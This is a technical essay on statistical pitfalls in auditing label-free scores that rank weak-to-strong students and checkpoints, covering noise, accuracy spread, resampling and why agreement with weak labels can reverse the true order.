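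Model size causes the same problem. Large students usually beat small ones, so a score that only rises with size will look good on a grid that mixes student sizes. For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and ranked them by how much worse each did on new data than on its training data. They calculated that a measure that captured only network depth, and guessed among networks of equal depth, would have had a tau of 0.362 on these models.

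They solve this by computing tau within small groups of models that differ in a single hyperparameter, averaging over the groups, and then averaging over the seven hyperparameters they varied. The depth-only measure's score then drops to 0.11, almost all of it from the groups in which depth varies. For weak-to-strong training, this means varying one setting at a time, such as the method or the learning rate, while holding the dataset, the supervisor and the student model fixed. The result for each setting is also worth reporting separately, because an estimator may be good at choosing the number of epochs and bad at choosing the method.

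In Mkrtchian's audit, the label-free score had a correlation (rho) of 0.91 with the official result across a grid of 45 configurations. Among the 30 that used the same calibration technique, the correlation was only 0.21 after Mkrtchian adjusted for their main settings, and could have been due to chance. The score was useful for finding a good region of the grid, but much less useful for choosing within it.

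Pooling can also make a good estimator look bad. If weak-label agreement is 20 points too low on one dataset and five points too low on another, the pooled order may be poor even though the order within each dataset is perfect. Ranking within groups fixes both problems.

It also helps to include a dummy estimator that ought to fail. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes such "sentinels" in the evaluation of translation metrics, including one that scores a translation without the original text. If a sentinel ranks near the top, something is wrong with the test. A sentinel for weak-to-strong training could use only the student's size and the number of training steps. An estimator that can't beat it adds nothing to what the developer knew before looking at any answers.

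Ranking by PGR introduces a less obvious kind of pooling, because it compares students with different supervisors and ceilings. The two DINO students described earlier rank in opposite orders by accuracy and by PGR, so an audit by PGR would mark an estimator wrong even if it estimated both accuracies exactly and put the more accurate student first. For a given student accuracy below the ceiling, PGR is also higher when the supervisor is worse, so an estimator could gain credit just by detecting poor supervisors. When the ceiling is only two points above the supervisor, a one-point change in student accuracy moves PGR by 0.5. The audit should therefore rank by student accuracy, or use PGR only among students with the same supervisor and ceiling.

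### Counting the same evidence many times

The 1,800 configurations described earlier come from only 180 training runs, each with ten checkpoints. Those runs cover only 36 combinations of method, supervisor and learning rate, each with five seeds. Neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so an estimator that overrates one run will probably overrate all ten of its checkpoints. A standard significance test will treat these as ten separate observations and overstate the evidence.

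The remedy is to resample whole combinations. An ordinary bootstrap draws configurations at random with replacement, recomputes the rank correlation, and repeats this thousands of times to measure how much the correlation varies. Here, one draws from the 36 combinations instead and includes all the seeds and checkpoints of each combination drawn. The resulting interval is usually wider and better reflects how much evidence the audit provides.

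On data from a 2023 competition, Mkrtchian found a rho of 0.54 across 51 configurations. A test that treated the configurations as independent gave p < 0.0001, but when Mkrtchian resampled the ten families of related configurations as blocks, the 95% interval for rho ran from −0.09 to 0.70.

The tasks need resampling too if the claim is about new tasks. For the rho of 0.91, resampling families gave an interval of 0.83 to 0.95, while resampling the machines in the recordings gave 0.24 to 0.97. The correlation was solid for those machines, but 15 machines are weak evidence about others. Adding seeds doesn't solve this. Zaveri trained each selected configuration with five seeds on 14 tasks and warns against treating the results as 70 independent observations. The extra seeds did show that the comparisons were fragile, because the seed determined which of the two selection rules came out ahead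 in 11 of the 14 tasks.

### Keeping the labels out of the estimator

Label-free estimators have settings, which can include the temperature of a confidence score, the set of models an agreement score compares, and the layer a representation score uses. It can also be unclear whether a higher score is better, since low agreement with the supervisor might mean that a student has corrected the supervisor's errors or that it has learned nothing. If the auditors try several settings and keep the one with the best rho, they have used the held-back labels to build the estimator, and the reported rho overstates what a developer without labels would get.

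Researchers can choose a ranking rule's settings on one group of tasks, freeze them, and run the audit on another. Zaveri developed a selection rule on two image datasets with visible target labels. For each of the 16 configurations with the best ordinary validation scores, the rule left each known kind of picture out of training in turn and measured accuracy on that kind. It then selected the configuration with the highest average accuracy minus the standard deviation across the kinds. Zaveri froze the rule before training anything on two further datasets. On those datasets, it beat ordinary validation by an average of 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.0, but lost on nine of the 14 tasks.

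The rule won five times and lost three when it chose a configuration ranked second to eighth by ordinary validation, but lost all six times when it chose one ranked lower. A shortlist of eight therefore looks better than one of 16, though Zaveri points out that this new rule would be based on these results and so would need to be tested on fresh data.

Mkrtchian's label-free score picked a configuration that detected almost nothing. Mkrtchian then added a rule that excludes the worst tenth of the grid by performance on labeled development data, and disclosed in the paper that the rule came after the failure. For the 2026 competition, Mkrtchian published the chosen configuration and the full rule in July, before the organizers released the labels needed to check the choice.

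Trying many estimators and reporting the winner has the same effect as trying many settings. With five configurations, a random order reaches a tau of 0.8 or more about 4% of the time. Among 35 unrelated estimators that order at random, at least one reaches it 77% of the time. Musgrave and colleagues tested 35 variants, but they had thousands of checkpoints per task and averaged over many tasks, so a high tau was much less likely to arise by chance. In a small audit, the auditor can measure the effect of chance by shuffling the true accuracies among the configurations (in whole runs), recomputing every estimator's tau and noting the highest. If the real winner's tau does not clearly exceed the highest values from many such shuffles, the audit has not shown that the winner ranks better than chance.

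Testing on new tasks is an even stronger check. Mkrtchian repeated the audit on three years of the same competition, with the same 51 configurations each time. The label-free score had a rho of 0.54 in 2023, −0.10 in 2024 and 0.81 in 2025.

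## Why is ranking hard when the accuracies lie close together?

With errors of the same size, an estimator can rank students almost perfectly when their accuracies are far apart and almost at random when they are close together. The rank correlation therefore depends on which configurations are compared as much as on the estimator.

### Accuracy spread and specific bias

Let $s$ be the accuracy spread, the standard deviation of true accuracy across the configurations, and let $t$ be the standard deviation of the estimator's specific bias. Assume that this bias is unrelated to accuracy and that sampling noise is negligible. Any shared bias drops out. The estimates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$ and a covariance of $s^2$ with the true accuracies, so the correlation between the two is

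$$r = \frac{s^2}{s\sqrt{s^2+t^2}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}$$

With $t = 2$ points, the Pearson correlation $r$ is 0.60 at a spread of 1.5 points and 0.83 at a spread of 3. If accuracies and biases are normally distributed, Spearman's rho is slightly lower (0.58 and 0.82), and the expected share of pairs in the right order is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. The table gives these quantities for four spreads, again with $t = 2$, along with the average selection regret when a developer picks one of ten configurations.

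| Accuracy spread | Correlation | Pairs in the right order | Regret of the top-ranked pick | Regret of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.15 | 55% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 1.5 points | 0.60 | 70% | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 3 points | 0.83 | 81% | 0.8 points | 4.6 points |
| 6 points | 0.95 | 90% | 0.5 points | 9.2 points |

When accuracies lie close together, ranking mistakes are more common but smaller. At a spread of 0.3 points, the ranking is close to random, but a random pick loses only half a point of accuracy. A developer who needs one good student may not mind a low rho on such a grid. It is a bigger problem for a researcher who hopes to combine ten improvements of 0.3 points each and has to recognize every one.

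The formula can overestimate or underestimate the correlation when the bias depends on accuracy. For example, if a score overrates students that copy their supervisor, and those students are also less accurate, the correlation can fall to zero or below, while the formula always gives a positive value.

Configurations with similar accuracies are hard to rank even when the full set spans a wide range. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examined close pairs of summarization systems using ROUGE-1, a score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. In one collection of systems, a fifth of all pairs were within half a ROUGE point, and the rank correlation with human judgment among those pairs was only about 0.08. The paper ranked text generators with a metric that needs reference summaries, but the same check works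 for any score. Developers can measure estimated gaps without true labels, so they could use an audit that reports pairwise accuracy separately for small and large estimated gaps to decide which gaps to treat as ties.

### A test on tweets and product reviews

Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues tested the effect of the spread in accuracy directly in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*. They used four text classifiers, which were a finetuned RoBERTa model, a linear model, and two prompted language models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers had to label tweets from GeoOLID, a dataset of more than 14,000 tweets from 15 US cities, as offensive or not, and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories as positive, neutral or negative.

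Rammouz and colleagues first trained a classifier on one domain (a city or category) and recorded which texts it got wrong. They then trained a second model, the error predictor, on those records to predict whether the classifier would be wrong on a new text. They estimated the classifier's accuracy on each of the other domains as the share of texts for which the error predictor predicted no mistake. They ranked the domains by this estimate, computed Spearman's rho against the true ranking, and repeated the procedure with each of the 15 domains as the source.

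Accuracy on the tweets averaged 81%, and it varied more between cities (a standard deviation of 2.8 points) than accuracy on the reviews varied between categories (1.5 points). The best of the six error predictors reached an average rho of 0.64 on the tweets (Gemma-3-12B) and 0.39 on the reviews (Llama-3.1-8B). A simpler estimate, GPT-4o-mini's average confidence in its own labels, reached only 0.25 on the tweets and 0.16 on the reviews.

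The formula roughly shows how much of the drop comes from spread. Llama-3.1-8B had an average rho of 0.63 on the tweets and 0.39 on the reviews. If rho stands in for the correlation, Llama's specific error is about 3.5 points on both datasets, so the narrower spread is enough to explain its worse ranking. Applied to Gemma's result on the tweets, the formula predicts a rho of about 0.40 on the reviews, but the actual figure was −0.02. The rho for GPT-4o-mini, used as an error predictor, fell from 0.53 on the tweets to −0.09 on the reviews. These two models must also have become worse at predicting errors, at least in the ways that matter for ranking.

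Rammouz and colleagues also widened the accuracy gaps artificially. They started with entirely correct predictions in one domain and added more errors in each successive one. As the gaps grew, rho rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. It was highest when they added errors only to texts that the error predictor had already flagged. Because that method makes the flags correct by construction, the results with randomly placed errors are better evidence about the effect of spread alone.

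The study ranked domains for a fixed classifier instead of ranking students, and it trained its error predictors on true labels from the source domain. In weak-to-strong training, those labels would have to come from a related task with known answers. The correlations of 0.39 and 0.64 therefore poorly predict how well anyone could rank students. The effect of spread still applies to students, because the arithmetic behind it is the same for domains and models.

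### The held-back labels are noisy too

An audit measures accuracy on a limited number of examples, so the order it treats as true is itself an estimate. Suppose two students differ by one point in true accuracy and exactly one of them is right on 10% of examples. For a gap $g$, a share $d$ of such examples and $n$ test items, the standard error of the measured gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}}$$

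With 1,000 items, the standard error of the measured difference is about one point, as large as the gap itself, and the measured order is right about 84% of the time. With about 3,800 items, the gap is 1.96 standard errors and the order is right about 97.5% of the time, but an ordinary significance test would still miss the difference in half of audits.

These figures assume that both students answer the same questions. If each student had its own 1,000 questions and their accuracies were 70% and 71%, the standard error of the difference would be two points, and the measured order would be right only 69% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise due to the choice of questions and noise due to a language model answering the same question differently on each attempt. Comparing models question by question reduces the noise due to question choice,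 sometimes enough to detect differences several times smaller, and averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise between attempts.

Noise in the measured accuracies limits how high a rank correlation an audit is likely to find. In the example with 1,000 shared questions, each student's own measurement noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. At a spread of 1.5 points, even a perfect estimator would have a correlation of only about 0.90 with the measured accuracies, and the estimator with a true correlation of 0.60 would have a measured correlation of about 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. The perfect estimator's correlation would fall to 0.58 at a spread of 0.5 points and to 0.27 at a spread of 0.2 points.

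*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) makes the same point about human ratings of generated text, where noise in the ratings keeps any metric from looking perfect. It adds that a metric can score well by luck when its errors happen to match those in one set of ratings. In an audit of students, this is more likely when the estimate and the true accuracy come from the same examples, because a student that happens to do well on a sample will also tend to agree more often with a mostly correct supervisor there. Computing the estimate on one half of the data and the accuracy on the other avoids this.

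Auditors can estimate the ceiling on rank correlation by splitting the held-back data in half, ranking the configurations by true accuracy on each half, and comparing the two orders. If the two orders have a rank correlation of only 0.5, an estimator that reaches 0.5 has done about as well as a second set of true labels the size of one half.

Noise can also make a spread look wider than it is. In GeoOLID, each city has about 930 tweets if the cities have equal shares. A single classifier's accuracy of 81% on 930 tweets has a standard error of 1.3 points, so part of the 2.8-point spread is probably noise.

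### Training again with a new seed

Variation between seeds is noise for a researcher who wants to know which method is better. For a developer who has trained ten students and wants to use the best one, a lucky seed is a real advantage, so seed variation is part of the spread in accuracy.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports repeated runs of one finetuning recipe that differed only in seed. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the usual sampling margin of error was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large. Error bars that cover only the choice of questions would have left out most of the uncertainty about the recipe.

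Running a few more seeds can reverse a ranking. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise and BECON, two methods for making a model hard to finetune for harmful purposes. In one attack with 20 epochs of finetuning, RepNoise had the better harmfulness score with the first seed, 15.7 against 27.5 (lower is better). With the next two seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored 24.6 both times. BECON had the better average over the three seeds, 25.6 against 32.3, and its scores varied far less.

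*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) trained nine methods for classifying video and audio, using three seeds for each. The three leading specialized methods averaged 70.95%, 70.81% and 70.17%, with standard deviations of about one point between seeds. When the paper ranked all nine methods separately for each seed, the top and bottom of the ranking were stable but the middle was not, which is typical when a few methods stand out and the rest are close together.

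Seed noise adds to the noise from the test set. Suppose two methods differ by one point on average, and each has a standard deviation of one point across seeds. With one run of each and the same 1,000 test items as before, the measured order is right about 72% of the time. An unlimited test set would raise this only to 76%, and it would still take about eight seeds per method for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors.

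### The signal-to-noise ratio

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, combined spread and noise in one ratio and tested whether it predicts reliable choices. Developers of large language models often train small models on several candidate datasets, then train the large model on the dataset whose small model scored best on a benchmark. Heineman and colleagues used models of several sizes trained on each of 25 datasets. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the two small models had the same order as the two 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. They called the share of matching pairs decision accuracy, which is pairwise accuracy with the large models' order as the truth.

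They defined a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few checkpoints of training, again divided by the average. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal alone and noise alone correlated little with it. On HellaSwag, scores barely moved between checkpoints, but the models scored close together. On ARC Challenge, the models were further apart, but a single model's score ranged over 1.7 points in its last 30 checkpoints.

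A developer can measure noise between the checkpoints of an existing run without training more models. To see whether checkpoints can replace repeated runs, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different random starting points and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more noise between checkpoints also had more noise between starting points and between data orders ($R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.86).

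Three changes improved the pairwise decisions:

- Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on an average of 30 tasks.
- Keeping only the 16 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test with the highest ratios raised it by 2.6 points on that test.
- Replacing right-or-wrong scores with a measure of how much probability a model gives the correct answer raised it from 77.0% to 83.7% on the 30-task average. On a set of difficult mathematics problems it rose from 51% to 90%. Small models solve hardly any of these problems, so counting solutions barely separates them.

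All these benchmarks have correct answers, and the study ranked pretraining datasets, so the percentages don't apply to label-free scores. But a developer can still average a label-free score over neighboring checkpoints in the same way and compute its ratio. A low ratio is a good reason to distrust the order. A high ratio is only weak evidence that the order is right, because a score that measured only the number of parameters would have a wide spread and no noise.

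### How far apart weak-to-strong students are

Published accuracy tables show how much accuracy varies among the configurations an estimator would have to rank. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compared eight training methods and reported the variation between runs. They mainly studied supervisors trained on a different kind of data than the student's, such as photographs from other wildlife cameras, but they also ran tests without such a shift. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, compared rules for deciding which weak labels to train on. One of their rules uses a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether its label is correct. The spreads below are standard deviations calculated from the published accuracies.

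| Source and task | Configurations compared | Range of accuracy | Spread | SD between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues, Amazon reviews, no shift | 7 methods | 70.0–70.4% | 0.2 points | 0.04–0.18 |
| Same, with the worst method included | 8 methods | 66.3–70.4% | 1.4 points | 0.04–0.18 |
| Same source, ImageNet photographs, no shift | 7 methods (worst left out) | 65.7–68.6% | 1.0 point | 0.04–0.24 |
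| Same source, wildlife photographs, new cameras | 8 methods | 46.8–52.8% | 1.8 points | 1.6–7.0 |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, general knowledge, 8B student | 6 label-selection rules | 82.6–84.9% | 0.9 points | |
| Same source, chess puzzles, 14B student | 4 label-selection rules | 33.4–44.1% | 4.4 points | |

On the Amazon reviews, the first seven methods are so close in accuracy that an estimator with a specific error of two points would order only about 53% of pairs correctly. Adding the eighth method, which did far worse than the rest, raises the spread to 1.4 points. An audit of all eight could therefore produce respectable results because of one failed method that nobody would have chosen.

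PGR makes the differences between these students look larger than they are. The supervisor reached 69.7% accuracy and the ceiling model 71.3%, so less than half a point of accuracy separates a PGR of 14% from one of 44%. PGR also magnifies measurement error, so it doesn't make the students easier to rank. The two best methods differ by 0.11 points of accuracy. If one of those two students were right and the other wrong on 10% of examples, an audit would need about 320,000 test items for that gap to reach 1.96 standard errors.

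On the wildlife photographs, the methods' averages have a spread of 1.8 points, but individual runs of one method vary by 1.6 to 7 points, so a single run is weak evidence of which method is best. Jeon and colleagues averaged ten runs. Each run had different supervisors, which probably explains part of the variation. The variation helps when the goal is to pick one finished student, because individual students across all methods and runs have a spread of about four points. At that spread, an estimator with a two-point specific error would have a correlation of about 0.9 with true accuracy. But the error may be larger here, because the supervisors were right on only 44% of the photographs.

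Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the spread across the six rules ranged from 0.7 to 2.3 points on the general-knowledge questions for the eight students they trained, and from 1.3 to 4.4 points on chess. They also compared their best rule with training on true labels. On the general-knowledge questions, the two results were less than a point apart for every student, and for five of the eight a paired test found no significant difference. The test accounts for random variation from the choice of questions but not from the seed, so the real uncertainty is larger.

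EleutherAI scored its students by ROC AUC, the probability that a student gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. On four of 25 datasets, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999, which left nothing to rank. The confidence loss beat the plain loss on 16 of the other 21. If it were no better than the plain loss, it would win at least that many only about 1.3% of the time. But two tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which suggests that the confidence loss tended to win by small margins and lose by larger ones. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, other methods will probably also score close together on them.

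The widest spread comes from the automated search by Wen and colleagues. On the chat preferences, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student, most of the hand-tuned methods had a PGR near 0.2, and the best reached 0.23. Five of the methods that the AI agents discovered had PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93, and the best of all reached 0.97. If the supervisor and the ceiling model were ten accuracy points apart, the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 would be 7.4 points. An estimator with a two-point specific error would rank that pair correctly more than 99% of the time, but it would rank two hand-tuned methods with PGRs of 0.20 and 0.23 correctly only about 54% of the time.

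The differences remained large on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports PGRs for the two methods tried on mathematics and code. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the other had 0.75 on mathematics and failed on code. Even a crude estimator could be useful when the candidates include methods as different as these.

The method that reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data gained only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, the production-scale model. Wen and colleagues suspect that they used the method poorly, since they elicited the model's preferences only through a single forced choice between two answers. But even with evaluation data, they could not tell whether the method had helped. If exactly one of the two models were right on 10% of examples, a half-point gap would need about 15,000 test items to reach 1.96 standard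 errors.

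## Does agreement with the weak labels put students and checkpoints in the right order?

Weak-label agreement is easy to compute because the supervisor can label as many held-out examples as the developer wants. It ranks one supervisor's students correctly if the supervisor's errors are independent of the students' errors. But students learn from labels that contain the supervisor's errors, so they tend to repeat some of them, and each repeated error raises their agreement score.

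### How inherited errors affect agreement

Take a task with two classes. Let $e$ be the supervisor's error rate, $c$ the student's error rate on the examples that the supervisor gets wrong, and $d$ the student's error rate on the examples that the supervisor gets right. The student then makes inherited errors on a share $ec$ of all examples and new errors on a share $(1-e)d$, so

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - ec - (1-e)d$$

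The student agrees with the supervisor when both are right and when both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)(1-d) + ec$$

New errors lower accuracy and agreement by the same amount, but inherited errors lower accuracy and raise agreement. Suppose the supervisor errs on 30% of examples. A student that copies 40% of those errors ($c = 0.4$) and makes new errors on 5% of the other examples ($d = 0.05$) has an accuracy of 84.5% and an agreement of 78.5%. A student with $c = 0.9$ and $d = 0.01$ has an accuracy of 72.3% and an agreement of 96.3%. Agreement therefore ranks the worse student first by almost 18 points, and using more held-out examples would make this ranking look more certain without correcting it.

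It is possible to say exactly when this happens. For two students of the same supervisor, let $x$ be the difference in their shares of inherited errors and $y$ the difference in their shares of new errors. Their accuracies differ by $-(x+y)$ and their agreements by $x-y$. The order is right when these two differences have the same sign, and their product is

$$-(x+y)(x-y) = y^2 - x^2$$

So agreement ranks the pair correctly if the students differ more in new errors than in inherited ones, and wrongly if they differ more in inherited errors. In the example, $x$ is 15 points and $y$ is −2.8 points. The same rule covers independent errors, where $c$ and $d$ are equal for each student, so $y$ is larger than $x$ whenever the supervisor is right more than half the time.

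### When disagreement is a good sign

One might conclude that developers should look for students that disagree with their supervisor. Disagreement consists of corrections, on a share $e(1-c)$ of examples, and new errors, on a share $(1-e)d$. The student's gain over the supervisor is the corrections minus the new errors, which gives

$$\text{gain} = \text{disagreement} - 2(1-e)d$$

If a student makes no new errors, every disagreement with the supervisor improves the student's accuracy. Charikar and colleagues proved a similar result for numerical predictions, with misfit in place of disagreement. If more than half of the disagreements are new errors, the student is worse than its supervisor. The table adds a third student, T, to the two above. The supervisor is again right 70% of the time.

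| | $c$ | $d$ | Agreement | Disagreement | New errors | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student R | 0.4 | 0.05 | 78.5% | 21.5% | 3.5% | 84.5% | +14.5 |
| Student S | 0.9 | 0.01 | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 72.3% | +2.3 |
| Student T | 0.5 | 0.30 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.0% | 64.0% | −6.0 |

Ranking by agreement puts S first, and ranking by disagreement puts T first. Both leave R, the best student, in the middle. A developer could rank the candidates by disagreement if they all made few new errors, or by agreement if they all inherited about the same errors, but it's hard to know which situation applies without true labels.

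Agreement does limit how far a student's accuracy can be from the supervisor's, because the two accuracies can't differ by more than the rate at which the student and supervisor disagree. S's accuracy must be within 3.7 points of the supervisor's, while R's, judged by agreement alone, could be anywhere from 48.5% to 91.5%. High agreement is therefore good evidence that a student is about as accurate as its supervisor, but developers usually want a student that is more accurate.

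With more than two classes, the two models can disagree and both be wrong. Such disagreements bring no gain, so one also has to subtract their share.

### Choosing a checkpoint within one run

Early in training, the student learns the task, and both $c$ and $d$ fall. Later it learns some of the supervisor's errors, so $c$ rises while $d$ continues to fall a little. If it also memorizes individual training labels, its answers on new examples can become more erratic, and $d$ rises again. The following invented run uses the same 70% supervisor.

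| Checkpoint | $c$ | $d$ | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 83.9% | 74.9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 76.1% | 86.9% |

Accuracy peaks at checkpoint 2 and agreement at checkpoint 4. Agreement puts only half of the ten checkpoint pairs in the right order, no better than guessing. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest agreement still beats keeping the last one by three points, because agreement also falls when accuracy declines at the end.

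Burns and colleagues found this pattern in real runs. On the language tasks, their standard procedure stopped training according to weak-label agreement on held-out examples. Across all their supervisor-student pairs, the checkpoint with the best true accuracy had a median PGR about 15 points above that of the last checkpoint and about 10 points above that of the one selected by weak-label agreement. Selecting by weak labels thus captured roughly a third of the possible improvement.

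Choosing checkpoints by weak labels instead of true labels reduced PGR more when the student was far stronger than its supervisor. In those cases, the reduction was about 15 points with naive finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss. This may be because the confidence loss keeps the student from learning so many of the supervisor's errors, so later checkpoints do less damage and a bad choice lowers PGR less. On reward modeling, where Burns and colleagues did not use early stopping, PGR was typically about 5 points higher at the best checkpoint than at the last.

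These figures may somewhat overstate the value of true labels, because Burns and colleagues picked the highest of many noisy test results, which likely includes some luck. If the supervisor and the ceiling model were 15 accuracy points apart, 10 points of PGR would be a selection regret of only 1.5 accuracy points.

### Why longer training can make students worse

Burns and colleagues point out that a student can overfit to its supervisor without seeing any example twice, although overfitting usually means that a model has seen the same examples too often. With unlimited training data, a student would best reproduce the weak labels by imitating the supervisor perfectly, errors included, and its PGR would then be zero.

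*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies this process in a setting simple enough for proofs. The inputs contain easy signals, hard signals and random noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy signals, so it guesses on inputs that have only hard ones. The student is a two-layer network that can use both kinds. Some inputs contain both an easy and a hard signal. The supervisor labels these correctly, so the student can learn the hard signals from them.

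Oh and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the student reaches a point early in training where it predicts the true label for every training example, including those with wrong weak labels. Its agreement with the weak labels at that point equals the supervisor's accuracy, and agreement can rise further only if the student learns the supervisor's errors. In a simulation with 20,000 examples and a supervisor with 85.1% accuracy, the student became nearly perfect on new data and then got worse as it fitted more of the weak labels. The proof covers the early success but not the later decline, which is an experimental result.

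With 2,000 examples, the student fitted all the weak labels and still ended up more accurate than the supervisor, but with 75 it fitted them all and was no better than the supervisor. Perfect agreement on the training data therefore doesn't show whether a student is good, which is a reason to compute agreement on held-out examples. However, held-out agreement can be high whether the student has learned the task or learned to imitate the supervisor.

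Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried to remove label errors before training. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer each mathematics question ten times and used its most common answer as the label for the 70-billion-parameter model. On grade-school problems, training on all the labels gave a PGR of 7%, meaning the student did little better than its supervisor. Keeping only the questions that the supervisor answered consistently raised PGR to 99% and accuracy from 75.2% to 80.3%.

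Cleaning the validation labels in the same way would lower $e$, but it would probably also leave easier questions. As Shi and colleagues raised the consistency threshold, the labels became steadily more accurate, but the questions became easier. On a set of harder problems, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Beyond some threshold, students trained on the filtered questions got worse. Ranking students by agreement on a validation set filtered like this would mostly compare them on questions that even the supervisor can answer, while a strong student's advantage should be on questions the supervisor can't answer.

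### Comparing methods and student sizes

When the candidates use different training methods, scoring by agreement favors naive finetuning, because that method trains the student to agree with the supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that the agreement of naively trained students was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. By the formulas above, these students inherited more errors than they added.

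The confidence loss lowered agreement considerably, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of its most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. In a two-class task, this happens only when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, choosing by agreement would very likely have selected naive finetuning over the much better confidence loss. That choice would have been right for smaller students, where the confidence loss did slightly worse.

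Larger students also agreed less with a given supervisor than smaller ones did, especially on the examples the supervisor got wrong. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model should have more capacity to fit the errors. On the language tasks, larger students were generally more accurate, so agreement tended to rank student sizes backwards. Agreement fell with student size on the chess puzzles too, but students of different sizes were about equally accurate when trained by the smallest supervisors, so lower agreement there did not indicate a better student.

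### Evidence for and against noisy validation sets

Research on noisy labels has tested the same kind of score more often, under the name "noisy validation accuracy", with results that look contradictory at first.

| Source | Candidates | Errors in the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Storkey | Checkpoints within a run | Random, class-dependent and example-dependent | About as good as clean labels in 93% of settings |
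| Bernhardt and colleagues | Two training methods | 40%, dependent on the image | Wrong order |
| Forouzesh and colleagues | Many image classifiers | Random in most of the synthetic datasets | Very low correlation with test accuracy when the validation set is small |

The 93% that Toner and Storkey report is the strongest evidence in favor. They also found that noisy early stopping did better than training for a fixed 100 to 150 epochs in 75% of settings. On handwritten digits with random label errors and the standard cross-entropy loss, it reached 88% accuracy, compared with 34% for training to the end. A developer whose supervisor made errors like these would lose a lot of accuracy by ignoring the noisy score.

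Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) give the clearest counterexample in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*. They trained two image classifiers on labels with a 40% error rate and evaluated both on 50,000 images whose labels had the same kind of errors. The first classifier used co-teaching, in which two networks pick out examples for each other that are likely to have correct labels. The second started from a network pretrained without labels and was deliberately given little protection against overfitting. The first had higher true accuracy (69.9% versus 65.8%) but agreed slightly less often with the noisy labels (45.9% versus 46.5%).

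Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, since the scores varied by only about 0.1 points when Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the evaluation with different noisy labels. By the ten-class formula from earlier, random errors would have produced noisy scores of about 43.3% for the first classifier and 41.0% for the second. The first classifier scored 2.6 points above its prediction and the second scored 5.5 points above. The second gained more from errors it shared with the labels, enough to cancel its true disadvantage of four points.

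The same paper includes a test with random errors, where the formula is almost exact. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 73.3%, the predicted and measured noisy scores were both 45.2%.

This result comes from a single pair of classifiers, and Bernhardt and colleagues expected the second to do badly with image-dependent errors. It shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often. Still, the comparison closely resembles one that matters in weak-to-strong training, between a method that resists the weak labels and one that follows them. Toner and Storkey compared checkpoints of one method at a time, and the share of inherited errors usually varies less between such checkpoints.

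Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) raise a different objection in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*. They found that accuracy on a small noisy validation set correlated very weakly with true test accuracy, and that the set had to be about ten times larger to do as well as their own score. Sampling noise probably accounts for much of this. If half of the labels in a ten-class task are wrong at random, differences in measured accuracy between models shrink to 44% of their true size. With 500 such examples, the standard error for a model with 70% true accuracy is equivalent to about five points of true accuracy. Sampling noise is a minor problem in weak-to-strong training as long as unlabeled examples are plentiful.

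Forouzesh and colleagues' own score, susceptibility, is more interesting for this purpose. They give a small batch of examples random labels, train the model on it for one step that doesn't affect the real training run, and measure how much the loss on that batch falls. They average the drop over the course of training. A model that quickly fits random labels has probably also memorized many of the wrong labels in its training set.

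On a dataset of small photographs with 50% label noise, training accuracy, which is agreement with the noisy training labels, had a correlation of 0.61 with true test accuracy. The correlation was 0.95 among the half of the models with the lowest susceptibility, which left out the models that had memorized errors. Low susceptibility alone was not enough either, because a model that always gives the same answer is not susceptible at all.

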